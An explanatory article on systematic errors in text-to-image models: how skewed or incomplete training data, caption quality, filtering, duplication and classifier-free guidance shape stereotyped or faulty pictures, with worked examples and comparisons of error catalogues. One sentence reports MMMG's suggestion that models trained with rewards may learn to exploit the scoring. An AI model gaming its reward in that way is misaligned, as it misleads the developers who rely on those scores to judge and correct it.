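# Systematic errors in text-to-image models trained on skewed or incomplete data

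## How text-to-image models learn, and what can be wrong with their data

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. It learns from an enormous collection of pictures, mostly from the web, each paired with a text caption. Researchers at the University of Toronto introduced the first modern text-to-image model, alignDRAW, in 2015. It produced pictures 32 pixels wide. In 2022, pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion were approaching the quality of photographs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), users of its tools alone were making 4 billion pictures a week by November 2026.

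Many of the mistakes text-to-image models make are systematic errors, which recur across related prompts, whatever random numbers (the seed) the model starts from. A mistake that disappears on the next try is a chance failure.

If a user enters the prompt "seven engineers at a table" twenty times, most of the pictures might show six or eight people, nearly all of them men. The wrong number can be seen by checking any one of those pictures against the prompt. The skew toward men can't be detected that way, because seven male engineers at a table fit the prompt, and such tables exist. Detecting it requires comparing the share of men across all twenty pictures with a baseline, such as the share among working engineers, an even split, or the share in the pictures the model learned from. A distortion is a systematic difference between the pictures as a group and such a baseline.

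In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) had people label pictures from two text-to-image models. Flux-1, from the company Black Forest Labs, showed men in 98% of its pictures for high-income roles, a group that included doctors, scientists and engineers. The figure for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 94%. Distorted and nonsensical pictures were removed before counting, so a model can make this kind of error even when each picture looks fine. The study compared the results with 8,000 pictures from Google Image Search but did not examine Flux-1's training data, so it leaves open whether that data caused the skew.

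### How a diffusion model learns and draws

Most text-to-image models since about 2020 have been diffusion models, which learn to clean up spoiled pictures. Training repeats four steps, billions of times in the largest runs:

1. The training program takes a picture *x* and its caption *c* from the dataset. A text encoder, a separate network, turns the caption into a list of numbers.
2. The program picks a noise level *t* at random and mixes the picture with random static, *ε*, to get *x_t = a_t·x + b_t·ε*. At low levels *a_t* is large and the picture stays recognisable; at the highest level almost nothing but static remains.
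3. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates which part of the mixture is static.
4. The program measures the squared difference between the estimate and the true static, ‖*ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)*‖², and adjusts the network's weights slightly to make it smaller.

Many models work the same way but save computing time by first compressing the picture with another network, an autoencoder, and adding the noise to the compressed version.

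Training lowers the average of this error over the whole dataset. If a concept (a thing, property, number or relation that a prompt can name) occurs in one picture in a million, it makes up about a millionth of that average, so getting it right lowers the average very little. Also, when a caption and a heavily noised picture are compatible with many clean pictures, the estimate with the lowest squared error is an average over all of them, weighted toward the common kinds.

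To draw, the model runs the cleaning on a canvas of pure static, with no original picture underneath. The network uses the user's prompt to estimate the static, and a procedure called the sampler removes part of that static. These steps then repeat; Porikli and Porikli used 20 rounds per picture. The broad layout tends to settle in the early rounds and the detail in the later ones. A setting called guidance pushes the picture harder towards the prompt but usually reduces variety.

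This loop has no step that counts the people or chooses their gender. If seven people appear at the table, the network has learned from captions that mentioned numbers what a noisy picture of seven people looks like. The prompt "Seven engineers at a table" is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open a property the picture must show, in this case the engineers' gender. The seed and the patterns in the network's weights determine that property.

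### Systems that work otherwise

OpenAI moved away from diffusion in March 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts DALL·E, a diffusion model, with the image generator in GPT-4o, an autoregressive model inside ChatGPT. An autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each one from the prompt and the pieces before it, much as a language model continues a text. *Præsentation af 4o-billedgenerering* (2025), the Danish edition of OpenAI's launch announcement, describes training on the joint distribution of online images and text, meaning that the model learned how pictures relate to language and to one another.

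GPT-4o may still use diffusion in part. The newsletter Interconnects reported outsiders' best guess, which is that GPT-4o drafts the picture autoregressively and a diffusion model then finishes it. The same announcement includes a sample picture of a whiteboard with a diagram of this process, but the text on the whiteboard comes from the sample's prompt and shouldn't be read as a technical specification. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a set of tests of GPT-4o's pictures, proposed a classification method to determine which kind of decoder the model uses.

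Less is public about the design of the 2026 models than about their features. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning and live web search to image generation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* explains that the system plans the composition and the spatial relations between elements before it generates any pixels. The card for the next version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, does not state an architecture. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page says that Google builds its current image models on its general-purpose Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* refers readers to the underlying Gemini model's card for the image model's architecture.

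A planning stage might well help with the seven people. It also makes the causes of errors harder to trace, because an assumption about engineers could come from text the system writes or looks up before drawing, as well as from its training images.

### Where the pictures come from

The best-documented source of training data is LAION-5B, an open dataset that the non-profit LAION released in 2022. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose recent monthly snapshots each hold around 3 billion pages. They searched the pages for images with alt-text and used that text as the captions. Web authors write alt-text for cases where the picture itself is of no use, such as a blind visitor's screen reader or a search engine's index.

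Schuhmann and colleagues dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with oversized, redundant and potentially malicious images. The main filter used CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers and scores how similar the lists are. The team discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and, using a multilingual version of CLIP, all other pairs that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. Of the remaining 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion have English captions, 2.26 billion have captions in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion have text too short or odd for the software to identify its language, often a product or place name.

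Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of this collection: the English subset, a high-resolution selection, and images that an automatic scorer had rated as attractive. Researchers can therefore search much of what the model learned from. Schuhmann and colleagues gave this as a reason for releasing the dataset, since closed data make it very hard, or impossible, to look for the causes of a model's behaviour. They also warned that the dataset was not a finished product and advised against using it in deployed systems without carefully studying the resulting biases.

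The companies behind the leading models publish nothing comparable. For Images 2.5, OpenAI lists three broad classes of data: public information from the internet, material from partners, and data that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. It says it filters for quality, personal information and harmful content, but gives no amounts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which covers a video model, is similarly brief. Outsiders can study the pictures such systems produce, but they cannot count what the training data contains.

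### Five faults in the data

Porikli and Porikli trace the risk of systematic errors to "incomplete sampling and inaccurate annotations". These two categories cover many data problems, but dividing them further helps because different problems need different remedies.

Skew means that some concepts, or some versions of a concept, are far more frequent in the training data than others. In LAION-5B, for example, Chinese accounts for 6.3% of the multilingual part, or roughly 140 million image-caption pairs, so there are about sixteen English captions for every Chinese one. If pages in different languages show different weddings, kitchens and streets, the pictures will be skewed toward what English-language pages show. Large datasets also have a long tail of concepts that each appear only rarely. A rare bird or a regional musical instrument may have a few dozen pictures among billions.

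The extreme end of the tail is a gap, a concept or combination of concepts that is absent or nearly absent from the data. A combination can be missing even when its parts are common. For example, a dataset can contain many school buses and many red things but no red school bus. A gap does not always cause a failure. alignDRAW, the earliest of these models, could recombine what it had learned to draw a red school bus, although its training data contained none. Experiments are needed to find out how far this ability extends.

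Captions can be wrong or vague even when the picture is well suited to training. Alt-text may be search-engine spam or an incoherent list of keywords. Even good matches in LAION-5B can have terse captions. When Schuhmann and colleagues searched it for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset, the first result was captioned "sun snow dog", which names the objects but omits the rolling. That may not matter much for recognising objects. BASIC, another image-text model, still achieved strong classification results with 5 billion of its 6.6 billion captions reduced to lists of object names. But a model that has to draw seven people *around* a table also needs captions that give numbers and spatial relations, and a team photograph captioned "our staff" gives no such information.

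Filtering becomes a problem when it removes some kinds of content more than others. CLIP's scores depend on what it learned. If it had seen few pictures of a particular regional dress, it could give a correct caption for that dress a low score, and the filter would discard the pair. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset inherited CLIP's flaws and biases through filtering, and that the small version they used may have removed good pairs. Safety filters carry the same risk, as does selecting attractive pictures, because the versions of a concept that remain then depend on someone's taste or a scorer's imitation of it.

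The last fault is duplication. When a shop's product photograph appears on thousands of pages, each copy counts separately in the average error that training lowers, although it adds no new information about what such products look like. Duplicates can therefore create a skew that doesn't show up in a count of distinct pictures, and a model may reproduce one particular image. LAION's pipeline removed some redundant images, and its makers listed further de-duplication as future work. Google DeepMind reports de-duplicating the training videos for Gemini Omni Flash "semantically", which suggests that it looked for videos with similar content as well as exact copies.

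### Three standards of error

An observer can see that a picture departs from some standard, but cannot see these faults in it. Three standards are in common use.

One standard for judging a generated picture is its prompt. If the user asked for seven engineers and the picture shows six, the picture is wrong, and no further facts are needed to establish that. Each picture can be checked by a person or by a judge model, which is a second model that classifies whether a generated picture matches the prompt or shows a given property.

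An image can also be judged against the real world. A bicycle with an unattached chain is wrong even if the prompt doesn't mention the chain. The same standard covers historical accuracy. OpenAI tested whether its models changed the race of people in prompts such as "the founding fathers", where the user names no race but the historical record establishes one. DALL·E 3 matched expectations 92% of the time and GPT-4o's generator 97%. When a user explicitly asks for something ahistorical, OpenAI wants the model to follow the prompt rather than the historical record.

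The remaining standard is a norm of fair representation, and here there is no agreed right answer. For underspecified prompts about individuals, such as "a doctor", OpenAI reported 86% men from DALL·E 3 and 79% from GPT-4o, and stated that its data did not imply a single "correct" balance. The pooled share also conceals something. When the company ran each of these prompts 20 times, only 46% of them produced more than one gender from GPT-4o, so over half gave twenty people of the same gender. OpenAI's other measure, Shannon entropy, points the same way. It runs from 0, when everyone falls in one class, to 1 for an even split, and GPT-4o scored 0.27. A 79-to-21 split within every prompt would have given about 0.74. The model seems to have treated many descriptions as strongly male or strongly female. (OpenAI calls this measure "skew", but what it measures is a distortion of outputs, which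 may or may not come from a skew in the data.)

These standards can conflict. OpenAI counts variety as a success for "a doctor" and as a failure for the founding fathers, so a developer who pushed for more variety everywhere would improve one result and damage the other. Progress on one standard also may not bring progress on another. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 different objects in a picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight. That was a large improvement in following the prompt, but the share of men fell by only seven points.

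A comparison with the training data serves a different purpose from all three. It can show whether the model copied an imbalance or enlarged it, but not whether 79% men is acceptable. If 70% of the comparable training pictures showed men and 79% of the outputs did, that would be bias amplification, and the data alone would not explain the result.

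## How the errors are catalogued

Researchers have compiled several lists of errors in generated images, and the lists overlap less than one might expect. Some sort images by visible fault, and others by how they depart from the prompt, whom they could harm, or what supposedly caused the error. The choice of categories matters when studying training data, because a study can only connect the data to errors that its categories cover.

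In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generated Photorealistic Images of Human Anatomy*, Muhr, Pan and colleagues (2024) prompted three models with "physician examining patient", and one result showed two physicians and no patient. Across their collection, two people in the same picture often had nearly identical faces, and every doctor had a stethoscope, even when the prompt said to leave it out. Catalogues would differ on what to count as the error in a picture that showed two male physicians with the same face, no patient, and a hand merging into the stethoscope it was holding.

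### Faults a viewer can see

Muhr and colleagues had medical uses in mind, such as anatomy teaching, where a viewer could mistake a badly drawn hand for a diseased one. They compared 180 trial pictures by eye and settled on five types of error. A body part can be missing (an arm without a hand), extra (a sixth finger), out of proportion, or turned in an impossible direction. The fifth type, configuration, covers parts that are disconnected, displaced or fused with something else. Annotators assign each error to one of five regions (face, torso, limbs, hands or feet) and grade it minor, moderate or severe.

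The grades feed into a score for the whole picture:

*S = Σ w_k · n_ijk / N_i*

Here *n_ijk* is the number of body parts of kind *i* (such as hands) with error type *j* at severity *k*, and *N_i* is the number of such parts that the picture shows or should show. The weight *w_k* is 0.2 for a minor error, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a severe one, and the sum covers all kinds of body part, error types and severities. In the picture of the physicians, one severely fused hand out of four adds 0.25 to the score. The absent patient, the matching faces and the choice of two men do not affect it. Because the score uses proportions, the team could compare pictures with different numbers of people. DALL-E 3 averaged 0.82, compared with 1.8 for Stable Diffusion XL and 2.1 for Stable Cascade, both from Stability AI.

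Four annotators labelled 240 pictures, eight from each model for each of ten prompts. Their manual limited them to errors visible at first glance. They labelled 60 of the pictures twice so that the team could calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.44 for the score and 0.45 for the simpler question of which errors were present in which region. It rose to 0.57 when the team sorted the pictures into three broad levels using each annotator's own range of scores, which removes differences in strictness. Muhr and colleagues call the agreement relatively poor. They attribute this to the complexity of the task and to annotators' differing assumptions about what normal anatomy looks like and which parts should be visible.

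Disagreement this large would weaken any study that tried to match errors to training data. Suppose the true correlation between a picture's error score and the rarity of its subject in the training data is 0.8. If we treat alpha as a rough measure of reliability, a single annotator's scores would correlate with rarity at only about 0.53 (0.8 × √0.44), even if rarity were measured perfectly.

GenBlemish-27K is a much larger collection, with 27,507 flawed regions marked in 6,025 pictures from more than 20 models. Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation*, built it to train a system that finds flaws and repaints them. They inspected the output of popular models and defined six broad dimensions: distorted anatomy, inconsistent attributes, spatial errors, deformed or redundant objects, faulty actions and interactions, and a miscellaneous class. These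 divide into 12 categories, including limb deformities, distorted faces and faulty text. After a calibration round, several annotators independently gave each flaw a centre point, a category and a short description. Each region is a circle around the centre point, with a radius of one-twentieth of the picture's height.

Shen and colleagues report agreement above 95%, but that figure compares the annotators' majority vote with an expert's check. It does not measure how often two annotators working alone chose the same category, so it cannot be compared with the 0.44 that Muhr and colleagues measured. Two annotators might well label the image of the physicians differently. Both would circle the fused hand, but one could call it distorted anatomy and the other a faulty interaction with an object. Neither would have an obvious place to circle for the absent patient, and the physicians' gender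 is not a flaw in any one part of the image.

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, wanted to help people tell generated photographs from real ones. They took a first set of categories from earlier research, guides for the public and online forums. They revised it while generating over 3,000 pictures and testing visitors to a website on 450 of them, mixed with 149 real photographs. The final list has five categories:

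- Anatomical implausibilities include extra fingers and overlong necks.
- Stylistic artifacts include waxy skin and the look of a film still.
- Functional implausibilities are objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings, along with garbled lettering and a backpack strap that merges into a jacket.
- Violations of physics include shadows that fall in different directions.
- Sociocultural implausibilities are scenes that a viewer would not expect in a given culture or period, such as swimwear at a funeral.

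Four of the co-authors independently labelled the 218 generated pictures that viewers had identified less than 80% of the time. Two others reviewed and edited each set of labels, and another checked them all for consistency. The team gives no figure for how far the four agreed before this review. The sociocultural category depends most on the labeller's judgement. One of its examples is a picture of two Japanese businessmen hugging in an office. Whether that is an error depends on the labeller's ideas about Japan and on the prompt, since a hug would be correct if someone had asked for one. The picture of the two physicians would not count as a sociocultural error, because real photographs often show two male doctors without a patient. Kamali and colleagues' categories would cover only the hand and the unusable stethoscope.

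The two larger studies also differ on which faults are common. In GenBlemish-27K, hands account for 46.8% of the marked regions and faces for another 15.7%. Kamali and colleagues found functional faults most often, in 58.7% of the pictures they labelled, followed by anatomical ones at 51.4%. Much of this difference probably arose because they kept the most convincing of their 3,000 pictures and then labelled only the harder ones, which excluded many of the worst hands. The studies also count faults differently, since a picture with six bad hands can add six regions to GenBlemish-27K but counts only once in Kamali and colleagues' percentages.

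Viewers' comments give yet another ranking. Kamali and colleagues used a language model to sort 34,675 comments from visitors, and found that 61% mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned functional faults. Functional faults also take longer to notice. Viewers' accuracy on pictures that contained them rose by 18 percentage points between one second and unlimited viewing, compared with 11 points for anatomical and stylistic faults. The common belief that these models mainly get hands wrong therefore comes partly from what people notice first.

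### Departures from the prompt

None of these three catalogues has a category for the missing patient. Finding that error requires comparing the picture with the prompt, and some benchmarks that do so have long lists of their own, such as FineGRAIN's 27 failure modes. Kasaei and Rohban argue in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) that such comparisons cover only half of the problem, because they check whether the requested things appear but not what else does. They use the word "hallucination" only for content that a model adds because of its own biases.

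They divide hallucinations into three kinds and give a condition for each:

- In an object hallucination, the prompt names a set of objects *O* and the picture contains a non-empty set *O′* with *O′ ∩ O = ∅*, meaning that the two sets have nothing in common. Their example is a bowl of apples that also contains oranges.
- In an attribute hallucination, the prompt gives an object no attributes and the picture shows one that the prompt does not imply. A "wedding cake" that always comes out tall, tiered and white is an example.
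- In a relation hallucination, the picture links two objects in a way that the prompt does not entail. "A man and a dog" may always produce a man walking a dog on a leash.

Under these conditions, the stethoscope is an object hallucination and the physicians' gender is an attribute hallucination. The missing patient is an ordinary failure to follow the prompt, a kind of error that Kasaei and Rohban deliberately exclude, and their scheme doesn't cover the fused hand either. The extra physician is harder to classify. If *O* is a list of kinds of things, it already includes "physician", so a second one adds nothing to the set, even though the model has plainly added a person.

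Underspecified prompts pose a more serious difficulty. A picture of a doctor has to show clothes, an age and a background that the prompt doesn't specify, so on a strict reading nearly every picture contains a hallucination. The examples avoid this by using words such as "always" and "consistently". They therefore describe a distortion across many pictures, whereas the formal conditions apply to a single picture. Vice and colleagues' three measures of bias also score distortion across many pictures.

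The definition also names bias as the cause of the error, but the conditions do not test for it. Oranges could appear among the apples because mixed fruit bowls dominate the training data, or because of an unlucky random seed. Kasaei and Rohban propose their scheme in a position paper and do not label any pictures, so nobody yet knows whether annotators could agree on what a prompt implies.

### Harms to people

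A stereotyped picture can do damage even when it has no visible faults. Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023) catalogue this damage in *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*. They began with eight papers on biased images, synthetic media and diffusion models, then found related work through an academic search engine and by hand. They analysed 83 of the papers they collected, using three broad categories fixed in advance: discrimination and exclusion, harmful misuse, and misinformation and disinformation. They drew the subcategories from the papers, then added risks that the papers had overlooked but that research on other technologies suggested.

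The result is a table of 22 risks. For each, Bird and colleagues name the kind of harm and who bears it, choosing from six groups: developers, the people who made the training images, the people shown in them, users, regulators, and anyone else the pictures affect. They also separate risks that researchers had only anticipated from those observed in a study. They do not describe a second, independent sorting of the papers, so there is no measure of how closely two sortings would agree.

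In this catalogue, the two physicians belong under gender bias, as a representational harm to users and to the people who see the picture. (A representational harm lies in how a group is portrayed, and an allocative harm in who gets resources or opportunities.) If a hospital printed the picture in a leaflet, miscommunication might apply too. The fused hand has no entry unless it misleads someone. Many of the 22 risks don't require an error. Fraud, copyright infringement and the replacement of illustrators become more likely as the pictures get better.

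A catalogue based on published papers omits any errors that those papers omit. Bird and colleagues partly addressed this in the last step of their method, where they listed religious bias and ageism together as a risk, though they could cite neither a prediction nor an observation of it. A year later, Muhr and colleagues asked for an old couple in a sauna and got people with somewhat wrinkled faces on smooth, youthful bodies. They believed that nobody had reported this type of bias before. They noticed it while generating the pictures, but their scoring system could not record it because nothing was wrong with the anatomy. Researchers can also find errors missing from the literature by starting with users, as a study of complaints on Reddit did.

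### Supposed causes

*MMMG* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also lists possible causes. It is a benchmark of 1,288 instructions for models that generate pictures, sound, speech or mixtures of these with text. After scoring the models, the team examined 146 errors in pictures from Google's Gemini 2.0 and 100 in pictures from GPT Image, the first version of OpenAI's current line of image generators. They grouped the errors by kind and gave "possible reasons" for each group.

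| Kind of error | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of objects | 49 | An extra spaceship |
| An associated object that the prompt had excluded | 31 | Tents that the user had asked to leave out |
| A required attribute missing | 28 | Four legs on a chair that should have five |
| A required logical relation missing | 25 | Two objects without the unusual relation requested |
| The wrong object, for lack of knowledge | 20 | The wrong flag for a country described by one of its cities |
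| Attributes on the wrong object | 17 | One object's colour on its neighbour |

Smaller groups, such as misspelled words and misplaced objects, make up the rest. The mix of errors partly reflects the benchmark, which has 40 instructions that ask for an exact number of objects and only 20 that ask for a spatial relation between two objects. The benchmark doesn't cover errors in the proportions between men and women, because Yao and colleagues score each picture against its instruction.

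From this analysis, Yao and colleagues concluded that most failures are "rooted in insufficient training data and training data bias". Neither Google nor OpenAI publishes the training data, and the researchers report no search of any dataset. They reasoned backwards from each error to a plausible explanation in the data. For example, nearly all chairs have four legs, so a model that has seen millions of them draws four. Captions rarely say which object has which colour, so colours end up on the wrong object. These explanations are sensible, and many of them are qualified in the tables with "may" or "likely", but the conclusion is stated without either qualification.

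Human annotators in the MMMG study agreed with one another 97.1% of the time, but they were judging whether outputs met the instructions. Nobody tested whether two experts would assign the same cause to the same error. The physicians example suggests that they might not. One expert could file the picture under wrong number of objects, which Yao and colleagues attribute partly to limited numeracy. Another could decide that the doctor's white coat had spread to the patient and file it under misplaced attributes, which they attribute to coarse captions. Each expert's choice of category would then determine the cause assigned to the error, without anyone having investigated it.

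Several of the listed reasons do not concern the data. Yao and colleagues attribute misspelled words to models working with pixels instead of characters. They blame randomness in generation when a model applies a rule to only some of the objects, for example when birds that should all face the same way do not. They trace a couple of errors to the later stage of training, in which a model earns rewards for good pictures and may learn to exploit the scoring. The reason they give for the largest group of errors, "limited numeracy", nearly restates the error.

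### Why the fault does not reveal the cause

Many different causes can produce the same faulty picture, such as one of a doctor without the requested patient. The training data may be skewed, with more photographs of doctors with colleagues than with patients. Captions such as "doctor at work" may leave out who is examining whom. The data could also be adequate, but the text encoder may fail to keep the roles of "physician" and "patient" apart. In some products, a chat model rewrites the user's prompt first and may drop the patient. The random seed may also have been unlucky, in which case the next nineteen pictures would all include a patient.

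Bayes' rule gives the condition under which a picture can favour one cause, *A*, over another, *B*:

*P(A | picture) / P(B | picture) = [P(picture | A) / P(picture | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]*

If a skew in the data and a weak text encoder would each produce such a picture 30% of the time, the ratio in square brackets is 1 and the picture does not change the odds. More pictures of the same kind can rule out an unlucky seed, but they cannot separate two causes that would produce them equally often. Separating them requires a test whose expected result depends on the cause. For example, in a model trained with more patients in the data, the error should fade if the skew is responsible but largely persist if the encoder is.

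In MMMG, Yao and colleagues suggest that a snowman without a carrot nose is hard to generate because the model has learned a spurious correlation between the two, which nearly always occur together. But across all instructions to leave something out, success rates ranged from 1% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 82% for GPT Image, with Gemini 2.0 at 28% and Gemini 2.5 at 68%. The companies' data probably don't differ enough in noseless snowmen to explain such a spread. The association may well exist in all of the datasets, and its effect may depend on how well a model handles the word "without".

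Other results fit the data explanation better. The models averaged only 34% on objects with uncommon attributes and 42% on unusual relations between objects, as expected if they had seen few examples. But the benchmark's makers judged what was uncommon without counting how often it occurs, and such prompts may also be harder for a model to interpret.

Muhr and colleagues make a similar inference. They found more anatomical errors in pictures of wrestlers and somersaulting athletes than in pictures of a parent with a baby, and noted that this matches earlier findings about scenes that are rare in training data. Yet the prompt with by far the worst score was "five people sunbathing on a beach", which scored 3.96, compared with 0.82 for the parent and baby. Beach photographs are common on the web, so the errors could instead arise because the figures are small, partly hide one another, and have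 bare limbs at odd angles.

A claim that a model amplifies a bias can rest on the wrong comparison. Bird and colleagues write that text-to-image models tend to amplify biases in their training data, and cite as an example that Stable Diffusion showed software developers as exclusively male, in contrast to employment statistics. This is a distortion relative to the workforce, but showing amplification requires a comparison with the training pictures. Bird and colleagues also observe that research on bias concentrates on datasets and neglects other stages of a model's development.

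### From data faults to tests

Reasoning from the data to the errors is safer than the reverse. Each of the five data faults (skew, gaps, poor captions, uneven filtering and duplication) makes certain errors more likely, and a researcher can test whether those errors occur. The table below lists the main possible errors. A positive result on the test in the fourth column shows that the error occurs, and the check in the last column could connect it to the data.

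Several of the tests require examining large numbers of pictures, which judge models do with uneven accuracy. Shen and colleagues describe vision-language models that accepted a six-fingered hand as plausible even after someone had highlighted it. In the MMMG study, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 96% of pictures when checking whether an excluded object was absent, but on 88% when counting objects. These tests therefore include human checks on a sample of the pictures.

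| Data fault | Errors it could produce | Example | Test for the error | Check on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew | Stereotyped people, generic places, unusual versions that revert to the usual one | "A doctor" almost always produces a man | Generate many pictures from an underspecified prompt and compare the shares with a baseline | Count the same versions in comparable training pictures |
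| Gap | Malformed rare objects, failed combinations, a familiar relative in place of the thing requested | A regional lute comes out as a guitar | Compare prompts for rare things or combinations with matched prompts for common ones | Search the data for the concept, then add examples and retrain |
| Wrong or vague captions | Wrong counts, misplaced attributes, confused positions and roles | "Physician examining patient" produces two physicians | Change one number, attribute or role in the prompt and see whether the picture changes to match | Rewrite the captions, keep the pictures and retrain |
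| Uneven filtering | Missing or narrowed versions of a concept, idealised bodies, a uniformly polished style | An old couple in a sauna have youthful skin | Request the missing versions by name and compare their quality and variety with those of common versions | Compare what the data contained before and after filtering |
| Duplication | Near-copies of one image, little variety across seeds | A prompt for a product returns the same shop photograph each time | Vary the seed and measure how similar the pictures are | Search for close matches in the training data and count the copies |

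## What theory predicts from skewed and missing data

In theory, a model that learned its training data perfectly would copy a skew without enlarging it. If men appear in 70% of the training pictures captioned "an engineer", they would appear in 70% of the model's pictures for that prompt.

### The perfect copy

The argument depends on the score, which is the direction in which a noisy picture would have to change to become more probable. A diffusion network learns the score indirectly: its estimate of the static, rescaled and with the sign reversed, is an estimate of the score. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, write out the ideal score for a finite set of training pictures. It pulls a noisy picture towards all of them at once, and the strength of each pull depends on

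*W_i = P(the noisy picture began as training picture i)*

At the highest noise level, the possible origins can't be told apart, so every training picture has the same *W*. As the noise falls, the closest training picture becomes the most likely origin. Its pull strengthens and brings the noisy picture closer still, until only one candidate, determined by the seed, is left. Because these steps exactly reverse the adding of noise, every training picture comes out equally often. If 70 of 100 training pictures of engineers show men, 70% of the generated ones will too. An image with fifty copies in the dataset would appear fifty times as often as an image with one.

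This ideal model, taken literally, can only reproduce its training pictures. A model that had learned the wider population those pictures came from would generate new pictures, but in the same proportions. The same holds for an autoregressive model, whose usual training loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

The argument applies only to captions that occur in the data. If no caption mentions a red school bus, no training step penalises a bad picture of one, so even a model that learned the data perfectly could still draw one badly. The 70% must also come from pictures with comparable captions, because pictures captioned "female engineer" may not affect what the model draws for "an engineer".

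### Why rare concepts fare worse

If we divide the training examples by concept, the average error that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, minimise is

*L = Σ f_k · L_k*

where *f_k* is the share of examples that show concept *k* and *L_k* is the average error on them. Suppose each adjustment of the network uses a batch of 2,000 pictures. A concept that occurs in one picture in a million then turns up about once in 500 batches, and the other 499 adjust the same network for other purposes.

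A small *f_k* does no harm by itself. A network with unlimited capacity and training time could bring every *L_k* to its minimum, which is why the perfect copy has no trouble with rare concepts. The harm comes when concepts compete for the same parts of a limited network. As an extreme case, imagine that a single number, *θ*, controls the shape of a stringed instrument. Guitars need *θ* = 0 and a regional lute needs *θ* = 1. If lutes make up 1% of the pictures, training minimises

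*0.99·θ² + 0.01·(1 − θ)²*

The minimum is at *θ* = 0.01, where guitars come out almost perfect and lutes come out almost as guitars. Real networks have billions of parameters and can keep many concepts apart, but their errors should go in the same direction, making rare things look too much like similar common ones.

Having few examples of something is a separate problem from those examples being a small share of the training data. Thirty photographs of a lute may not show which features belong to the instrument and which to those particular photographs, and a bigger network can't supply the missing information.

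### How guidance changes the proportions

Even a network that had learned the proportions perfectly could produce different ones, because most systems add guidance when they draw. Ho and Salimans train one network to work both with and without captions, by deleting the caption from some of the training examples. Deleting 10% or 20% of captions worked better than deleting half. At each drawing step, the network estimates a score with the prompt (conditional) and another without it (unconditional), and the sampler combines them:

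*guided score = (1 + w) × conditional score − w × unconditional score*

Setting *w* to 0 turns guidance off. A score is the slope of the logarithm of a probability density, so this combination is the slope for a new, "tilted" density, proportional to

*p(x|c)^(1+w) / p(x)^w*

Here *p(x|c)* is the density of picture *x* among pictures with caption *c*, and *p(x)* is its density in the whole dataset. Guidance therefore favours pictures that are more typical of the prompt than of the dataset.

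Suppose the pictures fall into two types, men and women, with no overlap. Suppose also that engineers differ from the rest of the dataset to the same degree in both types. The density then gives each type a weight equal to its share under the prompt, raised to the power 1 + *w*, divided by its overall share raised to the power *w*. With 70% men under the prompt, 50% overall and *w* = 2, the weights are:

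- men: 0.7³ / 0.5² = 1.372
- women: 0.3³ / 0.5² = 0.108

Men's share rises from 70% to 1.372 / 1.480, or about 93%. Other overall shares give very different results:

| Men in the whole dataset | *w* = 0 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 | *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 93% | 99% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 58% | 44% | 21% |

If the whole dataset is also 70% male, gender doesn't distinguish engineers from anyone else, and guidance doesn't change the ratio. If the dataset is 80% male, engineers are less male than average, and guidance exaggerates the difference until men become the minority of generated engineers. So counting the pictures captioned "engineer" isn't enough to predict the output, even for a perfectly trained network. The rise to 93% would be bias amplification, and its immediate cause would be a setting the user or developer can change.

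Shifts of this kind would produce the pattern OpenAI measured in GPT-4o, where over half of the prompts about individuals gave twenty people of the same gender. A strong skew in the data would also produce it, so the pattern doesn't show that guidance is the cause. Ho and Salimans warned that losing variety could do harm where the data underrepresents something.

### Where real samplers depart from the formula

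Guided samplers only approximate the tilted density. They apply guidance at every noise level, and tilting two noisy densities gives a different result from tilting the clean ones and then adding noise. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) show the difference with an example in which each "picture" is a single number. The variance of these numbers is 2 in the whole dataset and 1 under the prompt. At *w* = 2, the tilted density has a variance of 0.5. Their formulas give 0.39 for DDPM, a sampler that adds a little fresh noise at every step, and 0.25 for DDIM, which adds none. Without guidance, both samplers give the correct value of 1. Guided outputs in this example therefore vary even less than the tilted density, by an amount that depends on the sampler.

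The same problem occurs in models that fill in masked pieces instead of removing static. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports departures from the tilted density at every positive *w* in these models.

How guidance treats a minority under a single prompt matters most for stereotypes. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) treats the pictures under a prompt as several separate groups and the whole dataset as one round cloud. In the early, noisy steps, guidance pulls every picture harder towards the average of the groups, which lies closer to the larger one. By the time the groups separate, most pictures are already on the larger group's side. Guidance then no longer affects which group a picture joins, but it makes the pictures within each group more alike. In this account, female engineers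 disappear during the early steps, and weakening the guidance later would not bring them back.

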